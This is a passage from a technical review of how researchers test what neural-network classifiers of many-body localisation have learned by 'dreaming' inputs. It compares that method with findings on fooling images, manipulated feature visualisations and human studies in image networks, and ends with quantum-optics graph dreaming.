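| Power law, half as steep | 0, 1.7, 3.3, 5 | 8.3 |

The sum depends strongly on how far the spectrum rises and hardly at all on the shape of the rise. With 63 entries, an exponential scores 23% higher than a power law with the same total rise. The power law appears in this classifier's weights and in its dreams, but the classifier would rate an exponential spectrum as more localised than a genuine localised one.

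Some steepness detectors would fail the dreaming test. If a network used only the difference between the first and last entries, dreaming would change those two and leave the other 61 as they were. If the dreamed spectra are as smooth as the comparison with real spectra suggests, they are evidence against such a crude rule and show that the network responds to entries at many ranks, which is a modest but real finding.

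The actual network is nonlinear and may have learned much more than a weighted sum. The confidence term could also have favoured a rule that separates intermediate spectra well. But the dreams would look much the same whether or not the network learned more than a weighted sum, so other evidence is needed to show that it did.

### Networks with the same accuracy and different rules

The appendices of the 2017 paper contain better evidence about what such networks use. In one test, Schindler and colleagues mapped the transition region of one 18-site chain with all four combinations of confidence optimisation and weight decay switched on or off. They found that dropping the confidence term caused the shift described earlier, and that the network's performance became "pathological" without weight decay.

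Schindler and colleagues also gave some versions of the network a different input, either the density-matrix eigenvalues λ_k instead of their logarithms or the differences between successive entries of the entanglement spectrum. With both extra terms in the cost function, the phase diagrams from all three kinds of input agreed quantitatively. When they dropped either term, the networks still classified the labelled spectra perfectly, but the phase diagram depended on the kind of input. They conclude that the plain cost function has many minima, which correspond to different phase diagrams.

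The weights of the network trained on λ_k showed that it used only the first few inputs, which the paper interprets as a rediscovery of the Schmidt gap, λ_1 − λ_2. The network did not use the later inputs because the gradient for the weight V_jk contains the factor x_k, so training barely changes the weight of an input that is always close to zero. In the localised example with κ = 0.7, the eighth eigenvalue is only 0.0002, but its logarithm is among the larger entries of the entanglement spectrum.

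The weights are concentrated on the first few inputs, which is consistent with the network using the Schmidt gap, but other rules fit too. The sum of the second to fifth eigenvalues would also separate the regimes using the same inputs. Whichever rule it uses, this network reached perfect accuracy and produced the same phase diagram using almost none of the list. Neither result is therefore evidence that the original network uses the power law, which describes the whole list.

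Schindler and colleagues report that the network's confidence divided 100 eigenstates from the middle of a 16-site system's spectrum into thermal and localised much more clearly than the Schmidt gap did. But a steep function of the gap would also give values near 0 and 1, and the confidence optimisation makes the network's output steep. The clearer division is therefore compatible with a rule that uses little more information than the gap.

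The version trained on differences gave a more puzzling result. With one hidden layer, it did not reach perfect accuracy in any reasonable number of training steps, but with two it did so easily. Yet one hidden layer is enough to represent a good rule, because the differences add up to the total rise, which is far larger for localised spectra. The problem must therefore lie in the training. A possible cause is the small size of the inputs, since the differences in a random 18-site state average only about 0.03, compared with entries of about 5. The paper does not explain the result. Training may fail to find a simple rule even when one exists, and the same caution applies to the power law.

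Beetar repeated the comparison of cost functions for 12-site chains, using a similar network. Without the confidence term, the boundary lay near a disorder strength of 4 with no weight decay, near 3 with half the usual amount, and near 2.5 with the full amount, although the last network's classifications were uncertain over a wide range of disorder strengths. The confidence term narrowed this range and moved the boundary a little further towards weak disorder. Weight decay affected the boundary's position more than the confidence term did.

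Beetar also compared six activation functions, the nonlinear functions that the hidden units apply to their weighted sums. All six networks classified all 18,480 spectra from a disorder strength of 12 as localised, so he could not use those spectra to choose between them. He settled on SoftSign, v/(1 + |v|), partly because it was the only one with which training never diverged. Networks with the same accuracy but different activation functions could produce quite different dreams, because the slope of SoftSign falls towards zero for large inputs, whereas the slope of a ReLU stays at 1 for all positive inputs.

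### How far the answer depends on the set-up

The most thorough study of this dependence, Théveniaut and Alet's *Neural network setups for a precise detection of the many-body localization transition* (2019), used wave functions instead of entanglement spectra. They wrote each eigenstate as a combination of fixed arrangements of up and down spins and kept the 256 largest probabilities, in descending order. Their chains had 14 to 24 spins. The labelled data came mainly from disorder strengths of 0.25 and 12, the same as in 2017.

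They point out that a threshold on the largest probability already separates the two classes, so a neural network seems unnecessary for the labelled data. Its purpose is to classify the states in between. All their networks were 100% accurate on training and test data, so they had to look for other ways to choose between them. They extrapolated each network's boundary to an infinite chain, assuming a conventional sharp transition.

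| Set-up | Disorder of localised training data | Critical disorder |
|---|---|---|
| One network per chain length | 12 | 3.25 ± 0.09 |
| One network for four lengths | 8 | 4.19 ± 0.23 |
| One network for four lengths | 10 | 5.43 ± 0.98 |
| One network for four lengths | 12 | 5.80 ± 1.43 |
| Four lengths, length-blind | 12 | 5.63 ± 1.21 |
| Four lengths, length-blind, signed amplitudes | 12 | 7.86 ± 3.83 |

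In the length-blind set-up, a second output is trained to identify the chain length, while the hidden layer is trained to make this impossible. The last row uses the signed amplitudes instead of the probabilities.

The effect of the training data is probably real, although many of the error bars overlap. When Théveniaut and Alet estimated the transition separately for each trained network, they got 4.17 ± 0.04 with localised training data at a disorder strength of 8, and 5.74 ± 0.21 with localised data at 12. They had not expected this difference, because physicists generally regard all eigenstates above a disorder strength of 8 as strongly localised and very similar. Their explanation is that a network trained on localised states from closer to the transition accepts states at weaker disorder as localised. A steepness detector trained on entanglement spectra would behave the same way, since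 stronger disorder makes localised spectra steeper.

The weights of these networks largely show the rule they used. About half the hidden units had positive weights for the 40 or so largest probabilities and negative weights for the rest, and these units responded most to localised states. The other half had the opposite pattern. In effect, the networks measured how strongly the wave function concentrates on a few arrangements, which physicists already describe with quantities such as Σ p_i², where p_i is the probability of arrangement i.

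Théveniaut and Alet also compared the network's output with the entanglement entropy of individual eigenstates at a disorder strength of 3. The network consistently gave low-entropy states a high MBL confidence and high-entropy states a low one, but at intermediate entropy its confidence could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Entropy therefore explains most of the classification but not all of it. Plotting the 2017 network's output against the steepness of each spectrum would be an easy first check on the power-law claim.

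One of their warnings concerns ReLU units and dropout, both of which the 2017 network used. When they used ReLU units, 47% of the hidden units were "dead", giving an output of zero for every input. Another 37% detected localised states, and only 16% detected thermal ones. These proportions varied from one trained network to the next, and the boundary moved with them. Adding dropout made the output for individual eigenstates swing widely during training. Schindler and colleagues' network had 1,024 hidden units instead of 32 and took a different input, so the problem may have been much milder in their case.

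Such an imbalance would also affect dreams. If most active units detect localised states, a dream towards ETH works mainly by switching those units off. That leaves little gradient, and the input may stop changing well before it resembles a typical thermal spectrum.

### Removing the easy feature

Kausar, Rao and Wan (2020), in *Learning What a Machine Learns in a Many-Body Localization Transition*, found a localisation classifier that clearly relied on the wrong feature. They wanted to know whether a network would learn the usual criterion, the gaps between neighbouring energy levels. Their inputs were lists of energy levels from a 10-site chain with random fields in two directions. The thermal examples came from disorder strengths between 1.0 and 1.4, and the localised ones from 4.6 to 5.0.

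They used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position in the list. The smallest useful filter combines two neighbouring levels:

Z_i = F_1 E_i + F_2 E_{i+1}

If the filter's weights satisfy F_1 = −F_2, its output is proportional to the gap E_{i+1} − E_i. Kausar and colleagues trained the network 1,000 times. The test accuracy was always close to 100%, and the weights lay near the lines F_1 = −0.95 F_2 ± 0.36. The filter's output was therefore about F_2 times the gap, plus or minus 0.36 times the energy. Since F_2 varied greatly between runs without affecting the accuracy, they concluded that the gap was irrelevant. The network was using the size of the energies, which grows with disorder because stronger fields widen the whole energy range.

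To test this, Kausar and colleagues rescaled every list to run from −1 to 1 and trained the network again. The accuracy fell to about 70%, and the weights moved to F_1 ≈ −1.03 F_2 with almost no remainder, so the filter now passed only the gaps between neighbouring levels. With a filter that covers three levels, the accuracy rose to 82% and the weights approached the proportions 1 : −½ : −½, an equal mixture of the gap to the next level and the gap to the level after that. The network had led them to this second gap, a less familiar diagnostic, which they then checked independently. They calculated how it should be distributed in each regime and confirmed both predictions on simulated chains.

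The rescaling is more convincing evidence than the filter weights. If a filter passes only the gaps between neighbouring energies, the network can still work out the width of the energy range by adding them up. After rescaling, this width is always 2, so it carries no information. The interpretation is still open to doubt because the next layer gives each position in the list its own weight. The network could therefore use how the gaps vary between the edge and the middle of the spectrum, instead of their distribution.

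Steepness may play the same role for entanglement spectra that the energy range played for the energy-level classifier. The energy range was easy to learn and separated the extremes perfectly, so training did not require a finer feature. Dreaming would not have exposed this problem, because the classifier's dreams towards MBL would have had a wider energy range, as real localised spectra do, and would have looked like a success.

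Other researchers have tried to design learning methods that make the relevant feature easier to find. *Automated discovery of characteristic features of phase transitions in many-body localization* (2018) describes an almost entirely unsupervised method in which neural networks with conflicting objectives identify a new "order parameter" for the transition. *Many-body mobility edges in one dimension* (2026) uses feature-based learning with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks. Each connection in such a network applies an adjustable function of one variable, which researchers can plot and examine.

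### What transfer to other models can show

The transfer experiments by Beetar and colleagues, mentioned in the first section, seem to support the claim that these classifiers learn something general. Their network was nearly a copy of the 2017 network, with SoftSign units. They tested the star, a chain in which each spin also couples to its second neighbours, and a "bicycle wheel" that combines the star with the chain. Each system had 12 spins, and they averaged over 48 disorder realisations.

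For the chain with second-neighbour coupling, the boundary roughly agreed with earlier numerical work. No independent results were available for the star and the wheel, so the only check was that the thermal region grew with the number of connections, as expected. This is encouraging but not a precise test.

A network that only detected how steep the spectrum is would transfer just as well. Thermal eigenstates look nearly random in all these systems, so their spectra are flat, and weakly entangled states have steep spectra whatever the pattern of connections. Even if Beetar and colleagues are right about what their network learned, it may only recognise near-random spectra and classify everything else as localised, which it could do without having learned the power law. Beetar writes that proving what the network has learned is beyond the scope of his thesis.

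The test results point weakly in the same direction. For 12 spins, the average confidence in the correct class was 99.35% for thermal spectra and 99.99999% for localised ones. These correspond to logit differences of about 5 and 16, so the typical localised spectrum was much further from the decision boundary than the typical thermal one. A network that detects steepness would show this asymmetry, because localised spectra rise many times as far as thermal ones, but other rules could produce it too.

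### Tests that could decide the question

The tests below are proposals, not experiments from these papers. Most need only the trained networks and some artificial spectra, so they would take much less computation than diagonalising the chains. They should use the logit difference rather than the confidence, which is so close to 1 for all steep spectra that large differences could be hard to see.

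The most direct test is to give the network spectra with equal steepness but different shapes. The three curves in the table start at 0 and rise by 16.6 over 63 ranks, the same total rise as a power law with γ = 4. The "stretched" curve rises as the square root of k − 1.

| Rank k | Power law | Stretched | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 2.1 | 0.3 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 1.9 |
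| 32 | 13.9 | 11.7 | 8.3 |
| 63 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 |

If the network gives the power law a clearly higher MBL score than the other two curves, it has learned something about the shape. If all three scores are similar, or the exponential scores highest, it has not learned the power law in the strong sense. The test should be repeated with curves matched over only the first few ranks, since the network may measure steepness only there. Real spectra are also less regular than these curves, so adding the deviations of real localised spectra from their average would keep the artificial spectra closer to the training data.

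Varying γ also tests whether the network recognises power laws or only detects steepness. The entries of a random 18-site state rise by only about 1.8, and a power law with γ = 0.43 rises by the same amount but has a different shape. A steepness detector would give this power law about the same score as a thermal spectrum, while a network that recognises power laws would give it a higher MBL score. The steepness detector's score would be reasonable, because the estimate by Serbyn and colleagues implies that γ is greater than 4 in localised chains, but it would mean that the network relies on the value of the exponent and not on the form of the law.

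We can make a similar comparison with real spectra from the transition region. For each spectrum, we can calculate the total rise and the error of a straight-line fit against ln k, then check whether the fit error still helps predict the logit difference once the rise is known. This avoids artificial inputs, but straightness and steepness may vary together in real data, which would make their effects hard to separate.

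The dreams need to be repeated from sorted noise and from clearly thermal spectra, to show whether the power law appears when the start does not already contain part of it. There is no technical reason to avoid thermal starts, because with the cross-entropy a run from a thermal spectrum towards MBL begins with steps of nearly full size. It would also help to optimise each undecided spectrum separately towards both answers and subtract one result from the other. This cancels most of the structure inherited from the start and leaves mainly what the network added. If the difference is a straight line when plotted against ln k, the weak form of the claim would be much better supported.

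Dreaming with untrained networks, using the same starting spectra, constraints and averaging, would show how much of the result arises without training. Untrained networks have random weights, so their changes to the input should nearly cancel when averaged over 40 networks. Any power law in the averaged result would then come from the starting spectra or the ordering constraint.

An even better control would be a network for which a power law is known to be the wrong answer. One could train it to separate thermal spectra from artificial exponential ones, then start its dreams from the same undecided spectra as before. If its dreams also look like power laws, the 2017 figure does not distinguish the two kinds of network. If they look exponential, the method can detect the difference, and the original result becomes considerably more convincing.

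Finally, one could follow Kausar and colleagues and remove the easy feature before training. Subtracting the first entry of each spectrum and dividing by the total rise makes every list run from 0 to 1, so power laws with any exponent become the same curve, ln k / ln 63. Dreams from a new network trained on these rescaled spectra could no longer increase its activation by becoming steeper. If that network still classified the spectra well, shape alone would be enough to separate the regimes. This would show what a network can learn from the data without the easy feature, but only tests on the original network can show what that network learned.

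## How do dreamed inputs mislead in image networks?

Researchers have tested dreaming far more thoroughly on image networks than on physics data, partly because anyone can see when a picture looks wrong. Some of the failures they found depend on properties of images, but others come from how classifiers work in general and can affect a list of 63 numbers just as easily.

### Near-certain answers for meaningless inputs

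Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a trained network would classify with high confidence. They used two networks, LeNet, which classified handwritten digits, and AlexNet, which sorted photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They had hoped that people would recognise the pictures too, but many looked like static or abstract patterns, and they called these fooling images.

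Most of the fooling images came from an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of pictures and keeps the ones that the network classifies with the highest confidence. It changed either individual pixels or a formula that draws regular patterns.

| Network | What the algorithm changed | Rounds of selection | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Pixels | 200 | 99.99% |
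| Digits | Pattern formula | 200 | 99.99% |
| Photographs | Pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Photographs | Pattern formula | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For 45 of the 1,000 classes, even the least successful search found static that AlexNet assigned to that class with at least 99% confidence.

Gradient ascent, the same procedure as dreaming, produced mostly unrecognisable images. It started from the average training photograph plus a little noise and adjusted the image until the probability of one class reached 99.99%. Regularisation made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

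Nguyen and colleagues' explanation agrees with the likelihood-ratio argument above. The network only learns to separate classes, so the region it assigns to a class can be much larger than the part real examples occupy. The fooling image for "starfish", for example, has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water but no starfish.

For the localisation classifier, we can work out where some of these regions lie. Take any list of numbers v and multiply it by a factor t. Once t is large, the biases hardly matter, and whether a hidden unit is on depends only on the sign of V_j · v, where V_j is the unit's row of weights. The logit difference then grows in proportion to t:

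z(tv) ≈ t Σ_{j: V_j·v > 0} u_j (V_j · v)

Unless this sum is exactly zero, the network ends up assigning almost all the probability to one of the two classes, whether or not the list resembles an entanglement spectrum.

Having only two classes makes the problem worse. A class needs a logit lead of only 4.6 to reach 99% confidence in a two-class network, compared with 11.5 in a 1,000-class network whose other 999 logits are equal. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that more classes may make a network harder to fool. The localisation classifier has no "neither" output, so it labels even a meaningless list as thermal or localised.

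Many fooling images repeat the same pattern. When the researchers erased some of the copies, the network's confidence often fell a little, so each copy had added evidence. This failure is specific to image networks, which apply the same filters at every position. The localisation classifier has separate weights for each rank, so repeating a pattern along the list does not add evidence in this way.

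The leaf classifier of Neupert and colleagues, whose dreams still looked like noise, is a closer parallel because it also has two classes and a scientific purpose. Neupert and colleagues point out that it is hard to define what counts as similar to the training data. A network trained on photographs from one make of camera may fail on photographs from another, because the cameras produce different noise that people cannot see. Numerical rounding could cause the same problem for entanglement spectra. If the tail of each spectrum consisted of rounding errors, a classifier might learn error patterns specific to one diagonalisation routine. Discarding the smallest eigenvalues, as Schindler and colleagues did, reduces this risk.

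Noise is easier to spot in an image than in a spectrum. Sorting makes even random numbers rise smoothly, so a dreamed spectrum could be as meaningless as the dreamed leaves and still look plausible.

### Retraining and combining networks

Lewis had proposed adding unwanted creations to the training set as counterexamples. Nguyen and colleagues tested a version of this remedy by putting the fooling images into an extra class, training a new network, and searching for new fooling images.

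Retraining the network with fooling images as an extra class did not help with digits. After 15 rounds, the extra class made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found unrecognisable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. With photographs, adding 9,000 fooling images to the training set reduced the network's median confidence in new ones from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class because they were generated by the same kind of formula, so it had at least partly learned to detect the formula's style.

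The researchers suspect that retraining worked better for photographs because formula-drawn patterns resemble digits more than photographs. Entanglement spectra are simple curves, so they are probably closer to digits in this respect. A "neither" class would be worth trying for the localisation classifier, but it would need testing on meaningless spectra from several sources, not only the kind used for training.

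Another possible remedy is to use several networks, which might not all make the same mistake. The researchers trained pairs of networks that differed only in their random initial weights. Paired photograph networks gave the same label to 64% of the fooling images evolved for one of them, but both were at least 99% confident for only 6%. For digit networks, the figures were 46% and 27%. When the researchers evolved images to raise the average confidence of three networks with different architectures, the average still reached 90% or more for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

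The 40 networks of 2017 may share weaknesses in the same way. Schindler and colleagues also averaged the finished dreams instead of optimising one input for all the networks together. Because the networks are nonlinear, the average of 40 high-scoring inputs may not score highly. Feeding the averaged spectrum back into each network would quickly show whether it does.

### Small changes to real inputs

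Starting from a real example does not guarantee a meaningful result either. Neupert and colleagues took a leaf that their network classified correctly and changed every pixel value by 0.01, up or down according to the sign of the gradient:

x ← x − η · sign(∂L/∂x)

Here L is the distance between the network's output and the chosen wrong answer. One step was enough to make the network misclassify the leaf, although the change to the image was almost invisible. So whether the optimisation starts from noise or from a leaf, it produces an image that still looks mostly like the starting image but that the network confidently misclassifies.

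They then used a second, smaller network to generate altered leaf images and tested the first network on them. These images lowered its accuracy more than random noise of the same size did. They misled the first network more after one step than after many, because further steps fitted them too closely to the second network.

This problem is less severe for short lists. Consider a linear classifier with d inputs and weights of similar size w̄. Moving every input by ε in the most effective direction changes the logit by εdw̄. Independent random noise with standard deviation σ changes it by only about σ√d w̄, because most of the contributions cancel. To shift the logit by as much as the noise typically does, the optimiser therefore needs a change per input of

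ε = σ/√d

| Input | d | Change needed per input |
|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph, 227 × 227 pixels | 154,587 | 0.0025σ |
| Entanglement spectrum | 63 | 0.13σ |

The change to each entry of the spectrum must be about 50 times larger relative to the noise, so it is easier to see on a plot. However, the entries of real spectra do not vary independently. If they tend to shift together, the classifier may be sensitive to directions in which real spectra hardly vary, and smaller changes are then enough.

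The dreams of 2017 were not imperceptible changes of this kind, since the two groups of results differed visibly.

### Classes with several kinds of member

A class can contain examples that look nothing like each other. ImageNet's photographs of grocery stores include rows of fruit, cashiers, and shop fronts seen from the car park. Nothing steers a dream that starts from random noise towards just one of these, so different parts of the picture may develop towards different kinds of example. Using many random starts doesn't reliably solve the problem, since Erhan and colleagues found in 2009 that different starts usually led to the same final picture.

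In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) chose the starting pictures more carefully. They recorded the network's internal activity for each of the roughly 1,300 training photographs of a class and used it to sort the photographs into ten groups. They then averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each group and started a separate dream from each average.

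For "bell pepper", this produced separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers, some with one pepper and others with several. For "grocery store", it produced pictures of different kinds of produce and of the outside of a shop. For some of these pictures, the network assigned higher confidence to "custard apple" or "fig" than to "grocery store", which is reasonable given what was in the training photographs.

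However, an average of real photographs already contains much of the colour and layout that appear in the dream. The method is good for showing that a unit responds to several kinds of image, but less suited to showing that the network has learned everything visible in the dream.

The localised class in the 2017 data probably also contains two distinct groups, because the list kept from each spectrum only sometimes includes the largest eigenvalue. The network may use different hidden units for each group, and averaging many dreams could produce a curve that resembles neither kind of spectrum.

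The remedy is easier to apply to spectra than to photographs. One can group the localised spectra by whether they contain the largest eigenvalue, start dreams from the average of each group, and plot the results separately. These starts already have a localised shape, so they should only supplement the undecided starts.

### Separate behaviour for real and dreamed inputs

The failures described so far arise in ordinary networks. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) found two ways to deliberately build a network whose dreamed images have nothing to do with its behaviour on photographs.

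In one experiment, researchers added a detector to the Inception-V1 image classifier to distinguish dreamed images from photographs and switch a unit between two behaviours. The detector was right 99.5% of the time, because a dream that starts from noise does not look like a photograph at any stage. The researchers could then make the classifier's units produce each other's dreams, or even the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

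Dreamed images usually excite a unit much more than any photograph does, so the other method adds units that respond only at these extreme levels. In another network, ResNet-50, this made the dreamed images for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

Inspecting the architecture could reveal such additions. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, achieved a similar result by changing only the weights. They retrained a network so that optimisation from the usual starting region led towards a picture they had chosen, while an extra training term kept its responses to real photographs roughly the same. In ResNet-50, the dream for "wolf spider" came to resemble a Dalmatian. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 75.1%, and the output still separated wolf spiders from other classes almost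 perfectly.

Geirhos and colleagues propose comparing the dream with the real photographs that excite the unit most. Of the 100 photographs that most excited the wolf-spider output before the manipulation, about 72 were still in the top 100 afterwards. For an assault-rifle feature whose dream they had turned into a penguin, about 91 remained. The photographs therefore still showed what the unit responded to. The check needs suitable real data, though, and they point out that other researchers have found ways to manipulate which photographs excite a unit most.

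The manipulations show that a network's behaviour on real data does little to determine its response to other inputs. This matters for the localisation classifier even though there is no reason to suspect that anyone tampered with it. The problem can arise even with short inputs. Bareeva and colleagues first demonstrated their method on a small network whose inputs were just two numbers.

The choice of starting spectra in 2017 offers some protection against both kinds of manipulation, which depend on dreams passing through regions that contain no real data. The 2017 dreams started among real transition-region spectra, which the confidence optimisation had also used, so the network's behaviour there was relevant to how it classified real spectra. After 200,000 steps, the dreams may have reached regions where its behaviour was no longer relevant.

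Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the problem in an unaltered network. They dreamed ten images for each of ten classes of Inception-V1 and compared the activity in every layer with the activity for photographs. They measured similarity by rank correlation, which is high when two inputs excite the units of a layer in a similar order. They scaled it so that 1 was the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 was the similarity between photographs of different classes.

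The dreamed images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that the dream of a class was no more similar to photographs of that class than photographs of another class were. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

That conclusion is somewhat strong for a test of one network and one way of dreaming. Differences in the early layers are unsurprising, because those layers respond to textures and colours that dreamed images reproduce poorly. Differences in the middle layers are more worrying, because earlier work had found units there that respond to parts of objects. If the dream of a cat showed what the network responds to in photographs of cats, the dream and the photographs should produce some similar activity in those layers.

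The localisation classifier has only one hidden layer, so the same check would need only one comparison, the rank correlation between the activities of the 1,024 hidden units for a dreamed and a real localised spectrum. The reference values would come from pairs of real localised spectra and from pairs with one localised and one thermal spectrum. Rank correlation is suitable because it is not very sensitive to overall scale, and the dreams differed from real spectra in scale. A value near the localised–thermal reference would be a good reason to distrust the dream, although a high value would not prove that the dream is reliable.

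### What the highest-scoring input leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues also proved theorems about what a user can infer from a perfect dream. Each input is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a function f gives it a score between 0 and 1. The user learns the lowest- and highest-scoring inputs and their scores, f_min and f_max, and must then predict f(x) for other inputs x.

A user who always predicts the midpoint between f_min and f_max is never wrong by more than half the range, (f_max − f_min)/2. By the first theorem, no other method can guarantee a smaller error. For every prediction rule and every function f, there is another function f′ with the same minimum and maximum at the same inputs for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range at some input. This holds for neural networks in general, for piecewise linear functions, and even for functions known to be monotone, meaning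 that raising an input either never lowers the output or never raises it. By the second theorem, the user cannot even guarantee a correct prediction of whether f(x) is closer to the minimum or the maximum.

A simple example shows why. Suppose a classifier's confidence in MBL depends only on steepness, which we scale to run from r = 0 to r = 1. Two possible classifiers are

f(r) = r^10,  f′(r) = r^0.1

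Both networks give their lowest score at r = 0 and their highest at r = 1, so perfect dreams from the two would be identical. But at r = 0.5, the first gives a confidence of 0.001 and the second 0.93, so they would put the boundary between thermal and localised states in very different places. A dream can therefore suggest that steepness matters without showing how much is needed for a high score.

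The theorems concern guarantees, so they do not show that dreams are usually misleading. A function f′ that misleads the user always exists, but ordinary training may rarely produce it, a question Geirhos and colleagues leave open. The user in the theorems also has no access to the network. A researcher with access can calculate its output for any input and record how the score changes along the path of a dream, not only at the end.

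The path of a dream is particularly useful where the network is linear. A linear function of unbounded inputs increases fastest along its weight vector, so the dream's direction gives the relative weights of all the inputs. Geirhos and colleagues mention this exception, which applies to the localisation classifier as long as no hidden unit switches on or off. A single set of weights describes the network's behaviour along an almost straight path towards MBL, but if the path bends sharply, the end point combines several sets of weights and is harder to interpret.

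Some preliminary evidence suggests that this matters for people too. For 84 units of Inception-V1, Geirhos and colleagues compared how sharply the path turned with how well people had understood the units in an earlier experiment. People did better on units whose paths turned less in the first few steps (rank correlation of −0.36 between turning and understanding). But a measure of the whole path's straightness was unrelated to understanding, so linearity is at most part of the explanation.

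### How much the pictures help people

Even an accurate dreamed image is useful only if people can learn something from it. Borowski (2020) tested this in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw images that strongly or weakly excited part of a network, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. With dreamed images, they were right 82 ± 4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

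Dreamed images were informative, but real photographs that activated the same part of the network helped more. Participants were also faster and more confident with the photographs. This advantage held for both experts and lay people, and in most layers of the network. When participants saw only one reference image, their accuracy with dreamed images fell to 65 ± 5%, again lower than with photographs.

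These results are consistent with the theorems. In this test, one photograph excited the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, so participants never had to judge intermediate cases. The units also came from an ordinary trained network, for which people's guesses about the pictures may usually be right.

People often prefer dreamed images because they are supposed to separate what causes a response from what accompanies it in photographs. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, 2021) tested this by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph, such as a dog's head, would change a unit's response. They were right 68 ± 4% of the time with dreamed images and 60 ± 3% with no reference images. Other visualisations, which are simpler to produce, helped about as much.

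It is hard to know whether physicists would do better with dreamed spectra. People can recognise a dog's head at a glance, but nobody has everyday experience with entanglement spectra. On the other hand, a spectrum is a curve, so a physicist can fit it and measure its slope instead of relying on recognition. The accuracies from the human studies therefore do not carry over to spectra, but the comparison with real examples does. The 2017 figure includes real spectra that the network classified with full confidence. Ranking real spectra by their logit difference and showing examples from the whole range would be more informative. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues cite a similar recommendation, made for image networks to avoid giving too much weight to extreme inputs.

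### Changing the direction of ascent

Some recent work tries to improve the dreamed inputs. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) argue in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* that the ordinary gradient is often a poor direction to follow. One reason is that a tiny change in the input can switch a ReLU unit on or off, which adds or removes a whole component of the gradient.

They leave the network's output unchanged but replace this on–off switch with a gradual one when they calculate the direction. For the localisation classifier, the gradient ∂z/∂x_k = Σ_{j on} u_j V_jk would become

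d_k = Σ_j s_j u_j V_jk

where s_j rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the weighted sum of hidden unit j goes from strongly negative to strongly positive.

In the two-spin classifier with two hidden units, an ordinary dream cannot start from the state with λ = 0.5, 0.5, where the units' weighted sums are 0 and −0.51. If we use the cumulative normal distribution for s, the units contribute with strengths of 0.50 and 0.31, so the new direction is about (−1.0, 1.9) and the dream can move towards MBL.

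On photographs, the modified ascent produced recognisable features of the target class within ten steps and without a smoothness prior. Ostrich-like necks and beaks appeared in pictures that contained no ostriches. The researchers also replaced the gradient with the new direction in three other explanation methods, and tested all four methods on three networks with five quality measures. The new direction did better in 46 of the 60 comparisons. For ascent, it reduced the average infidelity, a measure of how badly an explanation predicts the effect of changing the input, by a factor of 2.8 to 5.5.

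This is better evidence than attractive pictures alone. But the smoothed direction is not the gradient of the network's score, so a small step along it may not raise the score. It also gives weight to hidden units that are off and have no effect on the output for that input. For spectra, one could run dreaming with the gradient and with the smoothed direction from the same starting inputs. Features that appear only with the smoothed direction might come from the smoothing, so one would need to check that changing them in real spectra changes the logit difference.

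## Where have dreamed inputs been checked independently?

A person looking at a dreamed image can judge only whether it resembles something familiar. A stronger test is possible if the network was trained to predict a quantity that can also be calculated or measured. Researchers can calculate or measure that quantity for the dreamed input without using the network, then compare the result with the network's prediction.

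### Quantum-optics experiments as graphs

In *Deep quantum graph dreaming*, Jaouni, Arlt and colleagues (2024) checked dreamed inputs independently for experiments that produce entangled photons. Each experiment sends four photons to four detectors, and each photon is in one of two modes, 0 or 1. A graph represents the experiment, with one vertex for each photon's path. An edge between two vertices stands for a crystal that may emit a pair of photons into those two paths (Jaouni's 2024 thesis, *Graph-Theoretical Approaches for Digital Discoveries in Quantum Optics*). The colours at the ends of the edge give the photons' modes, and its weight, between −1 and 1, gives the amplitude. There are six pairs of vertices with four colourings each, which makes 24 edges, and their weights are the network's whole input.

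Only events in which every detector receives one photon count. Such an event needs two edges that together touch each vertex exactly once, which is called a perfect matching. Four vertices can pair up in three ways, so the amplitude for finding all four photons in mode 0 is

A_0000 = ω_01 ω_23 + ω_02 ω_13 + ω_03 ω_12

where all the edges have colour 0 at both ends. The other 15 arrangements of modes have similar sums, and dividing all the amplitudes by a common factor makes their squares add up to 1.

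The networks learned to predict several properties, including fidelity with the GHZ state, (|0000⟩ + |1111⟩)/√2. Fidelity is the squared overlap of two states, so it is 1 only if the experiment produces exactly this state. A simple attempt would connect vertex 0 to 1 and vertex 2 to 3, using one edge of each pure colour per pair, all with weight 1. But an edge of colour 0 can also combine with one of colour 1, which adds two unwanted terms. We can cancel one of them by adding a perfect matching that produces the same term from a different pairing of the vertices, with edge weights whose product is −1.

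| Graph | Terms, all of equal size | GHZ fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 0000, 0011, 1100, 1111 | 0.50 |
| 0011 cancelled | 0000, 1100, 1111 | 0.67 |
| 1100 cancelled too | 0000, 1111 | 1.00 |

A second group of networks predicted the fidelity with the W state, an equal superposition of the four arrangements with exactly one photon in mode 1. A third property the network predicted was the purity, averaged over all ways of dividing the photons into two groups. For each division, the purity is Σ λ_k², where λ_k are the density-matrix eigenvalues, and it is 1 if the two groups are not entangled.

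### Recomputing the property of each dream

In their 2023 preprint, Jaouni and colleagues report generating 20 million random graphs. They rejected every graph with a property value above 0.5 so that the network could not memorise the best solutions. The typical error on graphs held out of training was about 0.002, but those graphs also had values of 0.5 or below.

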